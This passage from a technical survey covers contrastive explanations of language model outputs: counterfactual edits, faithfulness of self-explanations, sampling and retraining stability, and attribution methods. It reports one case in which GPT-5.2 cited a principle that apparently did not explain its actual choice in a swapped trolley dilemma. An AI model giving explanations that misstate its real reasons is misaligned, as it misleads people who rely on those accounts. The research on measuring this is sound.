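They asked seven models first for any edit that would change the answer and then for the smallest one. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3. "Overshoot" is how much further the edit went than necessary, as a share of the largest possible distance, averaged over the edits that worked.

| Task | Any edit: overshoot | Any edit: nearest one found | Smallest edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: nearest one found |
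|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 4% | 2% | 26% |
| House prices | 42% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

When o3 could make any edit, all its edits changed the answer, but many were extreme. To get a price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. When it had to make the smallest edit that would change the answer, only about 40 per cent of its edits changed it. No model found the smallest such edit more than 32 per cent of the time on any task.

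Both kinds of failure interfere with testing condition 4. An edit that changes the floors, bathrooms, bedrooms and area at once makes every statement about the original features false, so all of them would seem to meet the condition. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't produce the foil, so it can't be used to test the condition.

Mayne and colleagues considered several possible reasons for these failures. The models' answers were fairly stable, since 91 per cent of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. At least one model, o3, could apply the measure of distance, as it picked the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials. The pattern also held for three other measures of distance. But in 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the edited question. Telling the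 model to make such predictions raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

### Newer tests

Larger models may be better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Size had a much weaker relation to how close the edits were to the original text, and Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits.

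When the models were also asked to identify the important words before editing, their edits became smaller and more often changed words that people had marked as evidence, but fewer of the edits changed the answer. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a person while being a worse guide to what would change the model's answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a different kind of test. The study asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to explain their answers in ordinary words. Five other models then predicted how each would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. Most of the similar questions came from real data, such as the record of another patient who differed in one or two features. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of the prediction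 errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle would have favoured continuing in both cases, so it probably did not explain the first choice.

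These results are consistent with the earlier ones. An explanation can help someone predict nearby answers by mentioning the features that matter, without showing exactly how far a feature must change to produce the foil.

Training may also improve models' predictions about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the measured results of CHIVE's edits, asking each model whether an edit would change its own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones on new cases, including prompts from a different source. Training models to give open-ended explanations had weaker and more mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues note that predicting the effect of a known edit isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

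## Whether the contrast survives changed conditions

The tests so far change the words an explanation cites and keep everything else fixed. But an explanation of why the toy model produced "barking" rather than "crying" may no longer hold when the rest of the prompt changes, when the model samples its output, or when somebody retrains the model. Researchers use "stability" for all three cases, although the checks have little in common.

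### Changing the rest of the prompt

James Woodward calls a causal relation stable if it holds in many different background circumstances, especially those we consider important. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) defines background circumstances as anything the statement of cause and effect doesn't specify. For example, pressing the accelerator makes a car speed up only if the pedal is connected to the engine, which "pressing the accelerator" doesn't specify. A causal explanation requires the relation to hold in some circumstances, including the actual ones, but not in all. Instability therefore makes an explanation worse but not false, and none of Pruss's eleven conditions rules out unstable relations.

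Blanchard and colleagues point out that we can make a causal claim more stable by making it *broader* or more *guiding*. A broader claim holds in more circumstances. If a gene makes people take risks, "the gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can bungee-jump, while "the gene causes risk-taking" holds almost anywhere. A more guiding claim includes a circumstance that the relation depends on. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" becomes more guiding when we specify low-density cholesterol, because the high-density kind is mostly harmless.

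Under greedy decoding, adding "dog" changes the toy model's output from "crying" to "barking" only if the input contains "stop". Without "stop", the output is "walking" either way. We can make the claim a better guide by restricting it to inputs that contain "stop". We can make it broader by saying instead that adding "dog" lifts "barking" above "crying" whichever of the other two words are present. A user who wants "barking" needs the restricted version, because adding "dog" to an input without "stop" won't produce it.

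The toy model's logits are simple sums, so "dog" always adds 3 to the difference between "barking" and "crying". Real models combine words in more complicated ways, and "dog" presumably raises the logit for "barking" very little when the word before it is "hot". To estimate how stable its effect is, we could collect many sentences that contain "dog", run the model on each one with "dog" and then with a replacement such as "baby", and record the change in the logit difference. If "dog" shifts the difference towards "barking" in all of 100 randomly chosen sentences, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it does so in at least 97 per cent of the sentences we chose from.

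The average change doesn't measure how stable an effect is across sentences. A word that adds 3 to the logit difference in every sentence has the same average effect as one that adds 6 in half of them and nothing in the rest, but its effect is more stable. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer explanations that hold throughout a population to ones that are equally strong on average but hold in only part of it.

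The result also depends on which sentences we collect, and we have to stipulate that, as we do the probabilities in sense 2. We can easily compare two claims when one holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in others too. Otherwise, we need a way to count circumstances and weigh their importance.

### Keeping the random draw

When a model samples, its output may change after an edit only because the program has drawn a new random number. Reusing the same number avoids this, but the result then depends on how the program turns that number into a token, and some methods of doing so give results that seem wrong.

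Removing "stop" from the toy model's full input changes the probabilities of "barking", "crying" and "walking" from 0.736, 0.100 and 0.164 to 0.359, 0.049 and 0.592. "Barking" is 7.4 times as likely as "crying" on both inputs, but the sampled output can still change from one to the other. If the program lays the outputs end to end in that order, each taking up an interval as long as its probability, a draw of 0.38 gives "barking" with "stop", because the interval for "barking" runs from 0 to 0.736. Without "stop", that interval ends at 0.359, and the same draw gives "crying", whose interval runs from 0.359 to 0.408. The change in output therefore doesn't show that the model produced "barking" rather than "crying" because of "stop".

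Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, met this problem when they studied whether hospital patients who died would have lived under a computer's treatment plan. They proposed a condition called *counterfactual stability* to exclude such results. Suppose the model produced output i. Let p_i and p_j be the probabilities of i and of some other output j on the original input, and let p′_i and p′_j be their probabilities on the changed input. The condition is:

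If p′_i/p_i ≥ p′_j/p_j, the model would not have produced j on the changed input.

A change can therefore switch the prediction from i to j only if it multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. Removing "stop" multiplies the probabilities of both "barking" and "crying" by 0.488, so it can't switch the prediction from "barking" to "crying". It multiplies the probability of "walking" by 3.6, so it can switch the prediction from "barking" to "walking".

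This condition suits contrastive questions because the two factors are equal exactly when the logit difference between fact and foil stays the same. If removing a word doesn't change that difference, it can't switch the model's prediction from the fact to the foil.

### The Gumbel-max method

Oberst and Sontag prove that the *Gumbel-max trick* meets the condition. This is the sampling procedure mentioned earlier, which adds a random number to each logit and takes the highest total. To get each random number, the program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to g = −ln(−ln u).

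Numbers converted this way follow a Gumbel distribution, and the method selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. To find out what the model would have produced on a changed input, we keep every token's g and recalculate the logits.

For example, suppose the values of g for "barking", "crying" and "walking" are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4. On the full input, the totals are 6.2, 5.5 and 4.9, so the model produces "barking". Removing "stop" subtracts 1 from the totals for "barking" and "crying" and adds 1 to the total for "walking". The totals become 5.2, 4.5 and 5.9, so the model would produce "walking". The total for "crying" stays below the total for "barking" because both fall by the same amount.

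If nobody stored the random numbers, we know only that they made "barking" win. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw a set of numbers that fits this fact. They draw the winning total, then draw the other totals with the winner's as an upper limit, and subtract the logits from the totals. Many sets fit, so the counterfactual output is random, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes. In the toy model, the output without "stop" would still have been "barking" with probability 0.488 and "walking" with probability 0.512.

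Other sampling methods give different answers. The table shows the probability of each output when "stop" is removed from the input, given that the model sampled "barking" on the full input.

| Sampling method | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, in the order barking, crying, walking | 0.488 | 0.066 | 0.446 |
| One draw, in the order crying, barking, walking | 0.419 | 0 | 0.581 |
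| Gumbel-max | 0.488 | 0 | 0.512 |
| A fresh draw for the changed input | 0.359 | 0.049 | 0.592 |
| Any method with the same probabilities on each input | 0.129 to 0.488 | 0 to 0.066 | 0.446 to 0.804 |

All these methods give the same probabilities on each input, so no number of samples could distinguish them. The last row doesn't depend on the method. It proves that, in at least 51 per cent of the runs that gave "barking", the model would have produced something else without "stop".

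### Bounds instead of one answer

In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) recommend calculating such bounds when the underlying mechanism is unknown. In their example, a woman died of breast cancer after her insurer refused to pay for scans, and a court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her.

They also criticise counterfactual stability. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of the best outcome from 0.5 to 0.6, lowers the chance of a middling outcome from 0.3 to 0.2, and leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 0.2. A patient goes without the treatment and has a middling outcome. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, counterfactual stability allows the possibility that the treatment would have given her a bad outcome, because it lowers the probability of a middling outcome but not of a bad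 one.

Oberst and Sontag left open whether any method other than Gumbel-max meets their condition, and Haugh and Singal showed that Gumbel-max is not the only one. The choice of method makes no difference when we remove "stop" from the toy model's input, because every method that meets the condition gives the same answer, but it matters when we remove "dog". Given that the model sampled "barking", the condition allows the probability that it would have produced "walking" without "dog" to be anything from 0 to 0.19. Gumbel-max puts it at 0.05, but the condition doesn't favour that figure over others in the range.

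*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that bounds computed without any assumptions may be too wide to be useful, and proposes a different condition, *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under this condition, an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't be more probable in the counterfactual than it would ordinarily be after the change, and the outcome that did happen can't be less probable. For the toy model without "stop", this narrows the range for "barking" from 0.129–0.488 to 0.359–0.488. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) reports that counterfactual stability can also often make bounds much tighter. But data can't test any of these conditions, so anyone who uses one has to assume it holds.

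### Whether the sampler's code settles the matter

We can look up a language model's mechanism, which we can't do for a patient. If we have the program's code and the state of its random-number generator, we can apply both to the changed probabilities and get a single answer. Chatzi and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that if the change comes partway through a reply, restarting with the same seed would match the wrong random numbers to the tokens. Their program therefore stores the generator's state at every token.

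*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) distinguishes two interpretations of a model that samples. On the literal interpretation, the model includes its random-number generator and is deterministic. On the idealised interpretation, which Beckers thinks is the intended one, each token is truly random and the details of the sampler are irrelevant. He argues that to find out what the model might have produced on another prompt, we should simply run it on that prompt. The original output then gives no information about the counterfactual one, as in the "fresh draw" row of the table.

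Beckers objects that the Gumbel-max method fits neither interpretation, because it replaces the sampler but assumes the model is still the same. He adds that its tendency to produce outputs close to the original is a drawback for explanation, where we look for a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different output.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice with a theorem. Suppose a program adds independent random numbers, all from the same distribution, to the logits and takes the highest total. If there are more than two outputs, the numbers must follow a Gumbel distribution to reproduce the softmax probabilities. But a program can sample from those probabilities without adding anything to the logits. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and say they mainly follow precedent in research on human choice, where Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this form in 1927.

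The code determines what one installation would have done, which may be all an engineer tracing a fault needs to know. But it is a poor basis for claims about the trained model, because the sampling method isn't part of that model. An explanation of a particular sampled output should therefore either state the sampling method or rely only on bounds that hold for every method.

### Experiments with reused random numbers

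Chatzi and colleagues collected two 8-billion-parameter language models' replies to 2,000 questions. The models were Llama 3 and Ministral. They changed one token in a reply and had the model rewrite everything after it. With both models, the new text stayed closer to the original when the program reused the Gumbel numbers than when it drew new ones. Reusing a single draw with the tokens in a fixed order also kept the text closer than new draws did, but not as close as Gumbel-max did.

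Trivial edits could still have large effects. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a treasure island and ends up losing the love of her crew and family. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve and reused the same random numbers, the next few lines stayed almost the same, but the story ended with her reunited with a lost lover. So on that run, changing the name turned a sad ending into a happy one. This doesn't show that the model generally associates "Lyra" with sad endings, since other random numbers might have given the opposite result.

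The models also invented census records, in which people's sex was then changed. In Llama's records, the median income was the same for men and women. But when men became women, most of their incomes stayed the same or fell, and when women became men, most stayed the same or rose. The average change over many runs is safer evidence of bias than the proportion of people whose income changed, because only the proportion depends on the sampling method.

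Many programs sample only from a shortlist of the most likely tokens. Chatzi and colleagues note that Gumbel-max then no longer guarantees counterfactual stability. An edit can push the original token off the shortlist, and the token that replaces it can be one whose probability fell by a larger factor. In their tests, reusing the random numbers still kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

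Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. In one test they used MEMIT, a technique for altering a single fact in a model's weights, to make a version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. When the edited model continued unrelated Wikipedia sentences using the same random numbers as before, its continuations differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent, whereas an edit that affected nothing else would have left them unchanged. Other ways of modifying models changed the text more. Of 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6 per cent mentioned Rome after the edit. Some unrelated details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

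These results are good evidence that the edit had side effects, but the 10 to 15 per cent figure depends partly on the sampling method. A method that kept outputs less similar would probably have given a higher figure for the same edit.

Later work uses shared random numbers for other purposes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives two models the same numbers, which, according to Beckers, can reduce the number of samples needed to compare their quality. *Gumbel Machine* uses recovered numbers to control how closely a rewritten student essay resembles the original. Neither use requires Gumbel-max to predict correctly what a model would have produced.

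### Retraining the model

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that the program would have approved it if her income had been a little higher. She gets a better-paid job and reapplies, but the bank has retrained the program, and it refuses her again. The explanation was true of the old program, but she can no longer use it.

The smallest edits are the most fragile, because they only just produce the foil. In the earlier example with fractional inputs, lowering s by just over 0.75 puts "walking" barely ahead of "barking", and a slight change in the coefficients could reverse the order. Removing "stop" completely puts "walking" ahead by 0.5, and removing "dog" puts "crying" ahead of "barking" by 1. Suppose retraining shifts each lead by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Walking" then keeps its lead with probability 0.84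 and "crying" with probability 0.98.

Researchers have tried to predict, without retraining the model, which edits will survive. In 2022, Dutta and colleagues proposed a score for models made of many decision trees. The score is the model's average output at random points near the edited input, minus a penalty for how much those outputs vary. An edited input scores well if the model confidently predicts the foil throughout the area around it.

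Hamman and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, developed a similar measure for neural networks that accounts for how steeply the output can change near the edited input. A model's parameters can change greatly without affecting its output. In the toy model, replacing 2f with 100f in all three logits would leave every probability the same. It can therefore be misleading to assume, as earlier work often did, that retraining moves the parameters only a limited distance. Hamman and colleagues instead consider what they call "naturally-occurring" changes, and prove that an edit with a high enough score will probably still work after such a change. The guarantee applies only if retraining changes the model as they assume. The steepness is also not always known, so they test approximations.

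*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) defines the goal more directly. Given a set of permitted changes, such as a new training seed, slightly different data or different training settings, an edit is *δ-robust* if a model retrained at random within those limits has a probability of at least δ of classifying the edited input as the original model did. We can estimate this probability by retraining the model many times. If 30 retrained models all agree with the original, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of such models would. This is practical for a small loan model, but takes far too much computation for a large language model.

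This definition concerns only the edited input, which is enough for the loan applicant but not for a contrastive explanation. If we raise the constant in the toy model's logit for "crying" from 1 to 3.5, as in the earlier example of an update, the input without "dog" still gives "crying", so the edit counts as surviving. But the full input now gives "crying" too, so "dog" no longer makes the difference between "barking" and "crying". We also have to run the retrained model on the original input to check that the contrast has survived.

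## Attribution scores for one output against another

Searching for edits and retraining models both take many runs. It takes less computation to explain an output by giving each input word an *attribution score*, a number for how much that word contributed. Contrastive attribution scores each word's contribution to the logit difference between fact and foil, instead of to the fact's logit alone. Some methods can score every word by running the model once and working backwards through its calculation.

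### Three ways to score a word

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods that use the list of numbers into which a language model converts each token. Let D(x) be the logit difference between fact and foil on the input x, and let xᵢ be the list for token i. The *gradient*, ∇ᵢD(x), gives the rate at which D changes as each number in that list changes. The contrastive scores for token i are:

- *gradient norm*: ‖∇ᵢD(x)‖₁, the sum of the rates with any minus signs dropped
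- *gradient × input*: ∇ᵢD(x) · xᵢ, the sum of the rates after multiplying each by the matching number in xᵢ
- *erasure*: D(x) − D(x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ is the input with the numbers for token i set to zero

The ordinary versions of these methods use the fact's logit instead of D. Erasure measures the effect of an actual change but needs a separate run for each token. The gradient methods approximate that effect with less computation.

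In the toy model, each word is a single number and the logits are simple sums, so all three methods give the same scores on the full input.

| Question | "dog" | "stop" | "from" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "barking"? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Why "barking" rather than "crying"? | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Why "barking" rather than "walking"? | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The methods can disagree on other inputs. Without "stop", the toy model produces "walking", and we can ask why it produces that rather than "barking". Gradient × input and erasure give "dog" a score of −1, because the word favours "barking", and give the missing word "stop" a score of 0. Gradient norm gives "dog" 1 and "stop" 2, because it discards the gradient's sign and measures how sensitive the model is to a word even when the word is absent. No word in this input favours "walking" over "barking". The model produces "walking" because of the constant 1.5 in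 that word's logit and the absence of "stop", and scores for the words in the input can't reflect either of these.

### Identical scores, different conditions

"Barking" has a higher logit than "walking" when "stop" is present and a lower one when "stop" is absent, with or without "dog". So "dog" is neither necessary nor sufficient for "barking" to have the higher logit. Its score of 1 is still correct, because "dog" adds 1 to the logit of "barking" minus the logit of "walking".

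The scores alone can't show which words are necessary or sufficient. In the next table, the only change from the original toy model is to the constant in the logit of "walking", which was originally 1.5.

| Constant | Scores of "dog" and "stop" | Lead of "barking" on the full input | "Barking" beats "walking" if the input contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | either word |
| 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | "stop" |
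| 2.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | both words |

Comparing erasure scores with the lead solves half of this problem. Erasing a word reduces the lead by exactly the word's score, so the foil overtakes the fact if the score is larger than the lead. In the second row, the score of "stop" is larger than the lead of 1.5, but the score of "dog" isn't. In the last row, both scores are larger than the lead of 0.5, so the contrast depends on both words.

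This comparison doesn't show whether a word is sufficient, because that depends on inputs in which several other words have changed. It is also only approximate for gradient scores on a real model. Even if the foil's logit rises above the fact's, a third token may have a higher logit than both.

### Tracing the difference through a transformer

A transformer's logit for a token is the sum of what the model's layers contributed to it, though it isn't a simple sum of effects from each word. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the final list by a weight for that token and adds up the results.

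*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this to score words. It calculates how much each position adds to a token's logit through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions. By the middle layers, though, the list of numbers at one position contains information from several words, so the paper uses a method called ALTI to estimate each word's share of each list.

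In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the list at the first position and a quarter of the list at the second, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. In general, a word's *ALTI-Logit* score for a token is

Σ (amount that position j adds to the token's logit at layer l) × (the word's share of the list at position j entering layer l),

summed over all layers and positions. The contrastive score is the word's score for the fact minus its score for the foil. The amounts follow from the model's weights, but the shares depend on an assumption that each layer mixes the earlier lists in fixed proportions.

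*Layer-wise relevance propagation* works backwards from the output. It treats the logit difference as an amount of "relevance" and divides this among the internal values that produced it, then repeats the process until it reaches the input. If R(i←j) is the relevance that passes from value j back to value i, then

R(j) = Σᵢ R(i←j) and R(i) = Σⱼ R(i←j).

The first equation divides all of j's relevance among its sources, and the second adds up the relevance that i receives. A transformer also multiplies values and applies softmax. Researchers have proposed several rules for dividing relevance at those steps, and different rules give different scores.

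Scores also differ between methods when words interact. Suppose the fact's lead over the foil is 4ds − 1, so that "dog" and "stop" raise the lead only when both are present. Erasing either word removes 4 points, so each gets an erasure score of 4, although the two words together add only 4. If the lead is instead 4(d + s − ds) − 1, either word alone adds the full 4 points. Erasing just one then changes nothing, so both words get a score of 0 even though they are relevant to the lead.

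A popular method called *SHAP* averages the effect of adding a word over every possible order of adding the words. It gives each word a score of 2 whether both words are necessary or each is sufficient, so the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

These disagreements occur in practice. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, GPT-2 correctly chooses "has" rather than "have" because the subject of the sentence, "report", is singular. ALTI-Logit picks out "report", but gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure don't, and their results also differ from one another.

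### Agreement with the rules of grammar

Yin and Neubig compared scores with the rules of English grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of slightly different sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" is acceptable and "Katherine can't help himself" is not. Here "herself" is the fact, "himself" is the foil, and "Katherine" is the word that determines which is correct.

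They wrote rules to find the deciding words automatically and scored the words on GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. They describe the test as covering 12 types of sentence, which BLiMP calls paradigms, although their tables list 11. They measured agreement in three ways:

- the *dot product*, which is the total score of the deciding words
- the *probes needed*, which is how many other words rank above the first deciding word
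- the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average of 1 divided by that word's rank, so that 1 means it always came first

On average, contrastive scores agreed with the rules better than ordinary scores did. Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for four of the paradigms on GPT-2.

| Example | Random | Gradient × input: ordinary | Gradient × input: contrastive | Erasure: ordinary | Erasure: contrastive |
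|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Katherine can't help herself/himself" | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| "Even these trucks have often/ever slowed" | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear" | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| "Phillip was lifting this mouse/mice" | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

In the last row, contrastive scores did worse. The deciding word, "this", comes immediately before the noun, and ordinary gradient × input usually marks the last word whatever the question. It can therefore get a nearly perfect result here without detecting agreement between "this" and "mouse". Yin and Neubig found that the advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the gap. There were exceptions with GPT-Neo too. On sentences like the one about trucks, making erasure contrastive lowered its result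 from 0.96 to 0.56.

Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test on six models and found that ALTI-Logit agreed with the rules more closely than the gradient methods and erasure did. They left out two of the paradigms because, in sentences such as "Many people have hidden away", a model could predict "have" from either "many" or "people", but the rule counts only "people" as correct.

The same doubt applies to the other paradigms. The rules identify the word that makes a sentence grammatical, but a model might produce the right word for another reason. Suppose a model produced "herself" because its training text often had "herself" after "help". An accurate attribution method would then mark "help", and this test would count that as a mistake. Agreement with a rule is evidence about what the model used only if we already have reason to think the model follows the rule.

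Jacovi and colleagues (2021) tested the model more directly. According to Yin and Neubig, Jacovi's team erased a feature from the input of a text classifier, kept only the part of the classifier's internal state that separates the fact from the foil, and compared the probabilities of the two classes before and after the erasure. In the toy model, erasing "from" would not change this measure, because it lowers every logit equally. The method measures an effect on the model and doesn't need a rule about which words should matter. Yin and Neubig warn that such methods may take too much computation for long inputs with many possible foils.

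### Whether scores help people predict the output

Yin and Neubig also tested whether scores help people. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself", and asked which one GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. The students gave 4,000 answers in all. In half the examples, the model had predicted the correct word.

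| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Correct when the model was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrastive scores raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over ordinary scores. If contrast made no difference, a gain this large would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. Contrastive erasure affected the students' opinions much more than their accuracy. When the model was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation, the students did hardly better than guessing, whichever explanation they had.

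Yin and Neubig also took a common word as the fact, calculated scores against 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils that had similar scores. When the fact was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". This suggests that GPT-2 uses similar evidence to reject all these words. Such groups may also help when someone's foil is "a female pronoun" and not one particular token.

### Explaining real failures

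Most of these tests used short sentences. Tan and colleagues, in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied contrastive attribution to mistakes that two small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks. They took the first wrong token in the model's answer as the fact and a better token as the foil. They used greedy decoding and computed the attributions with AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers.

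To find the first wrong token, they asked four other language models to identify it, and people checked the cases in which at least two of the four agreed. If they found no suitable foil among the model's own ten most likely tokens, they looked at those of a larger model, and after that they chose one by hand. They kept a pair only if it met two conditions:

- putting the foil in place of the fact led to a correct answer
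- the fact's logit was more than 1 higher than the foil's, because rounding can change the difference by about 0.5

Most failures had no pair that met these conditions.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | No foil found | Usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | using software tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 68% | 17.0% |
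| MATH | mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 36.8% | 19.6% |

The results therefore apply to mistakes that one different token could have prevented, and are of little use for explaining answers that were wrong from the start or went wrong gradually. Tan and colleagues also tried three other foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the fact stayed the same.

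On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the scores of the input words alone suggested a reason for most of the mistakes. In one example, the prompt asks for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been allowed. If the model had taken the instruction into account, the word "commas" should have had a negative score, counting against the comma. It had one in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

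In a programming example, the model had to write code to list the even digits between a and b, where either number could be larger. It started the range at a instead of the smaller number. The scores suggest that it relied too heavily on an earlier "(a" in the function's signature.

To say that a model gave a word too little weight, someone must judge how much weight the word should have had. This is easy for an instruction that forbids commas, but harder in other cases. Two people sorted the failures by pattern and at first agreed on only 39 to 58 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83 per cent of a set of programming failures.

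In mathematics, a substantial share of the mistakes remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the model's internal states. In one, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and chose "0" as the next digit, although the correct digit is 1. No input word accounts for this mistake, because it happened somewhere in the arithmetic. Tan and colleagues think that explaining it may require scores for individual neurons. In another case, most of the relevance went to a marker at the start of the text and very little to the reasoning in the prompt. Similarly, the toy model's preference for "walking" when "stop" is absent comes from a constant, not a word.

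They also ran larger models on the IFEval failures. The larger models usually preferred the foil, and the scores became more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But the scores approximately sum to the logit difference, so some must become more negative when a model switches to the foil. The change in the instructions' score, from slightly positive or zero to clearly negative, is more informative, because the drop could have come from other parts of the prompt instead.

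### What masking tests measure

One way to test scores without relying on human judgement is to mask the highest-scoring words and see whether the output changes. Tan and colleagues did this for 60 failures, masking one word after another, starting with the highest score, until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures in which the model dropped the wrong token |
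|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, another version of relevance propagation | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is good evidence that relevance propagation is more efficient than the gradient at finding words that affect the output. A comparison with random masking would make it more convincing, since a model may easily stop producing a token whichever words are masked.

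The test also doesn't check the contrast, because it counts any change away from the wrong token, even if the model doesn't switch to the foil. In the toy model, "dog" has a positive score for "barking" rather than "walking". Masking it changes the output to "crying", but the logit of "barking" is still 0.5 higher than that of "walking". A test of a contrastive score should check whether masking the word makes the foil's logit higher than the fact's.

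### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used scores can fail to show how a model responds to a change in its input. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output on this input minus its average output on a set of comparison inputs, called the *baseline*.
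- *Linearity*: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. *Integrated Gradients*, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, also has them if the model is smooth enough.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes we are interested in. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to behave in any of the ways we are trying to distinguish within that range, and to be piecewise linear with a few bends outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this second assumption.

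Suppose a rule uses the scores to decide whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. Let a be the rule's lowest probability of being correct across all models whose output would rise, and b its lowest probability of being correct across all models whose output would fall. By the theorem, a + b can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin reaches this limit without using the scores, since a and b are then both 0.5.

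A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature's actual value is 1, its baseline value is 0, and the output is 2 at both. Completeness requires a score of 2 − 2 = 0. But the output could be rising, falling or flat as the feature passes 1, and the score would still be 0. The general proof likewise fixes how the model behaves near the input, then changes the output further away to give the score any chosen value.

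The same problem arises when a foil is named. The output in this example could be the logit difference between a fact and a foil, which could rise or fall while the score stays at 0. A more general version of the theorem lets us choose the scores for every output at once without changing how any output behaves near the input, so subtracting the foil's score from the fact's can't recover that behavior.

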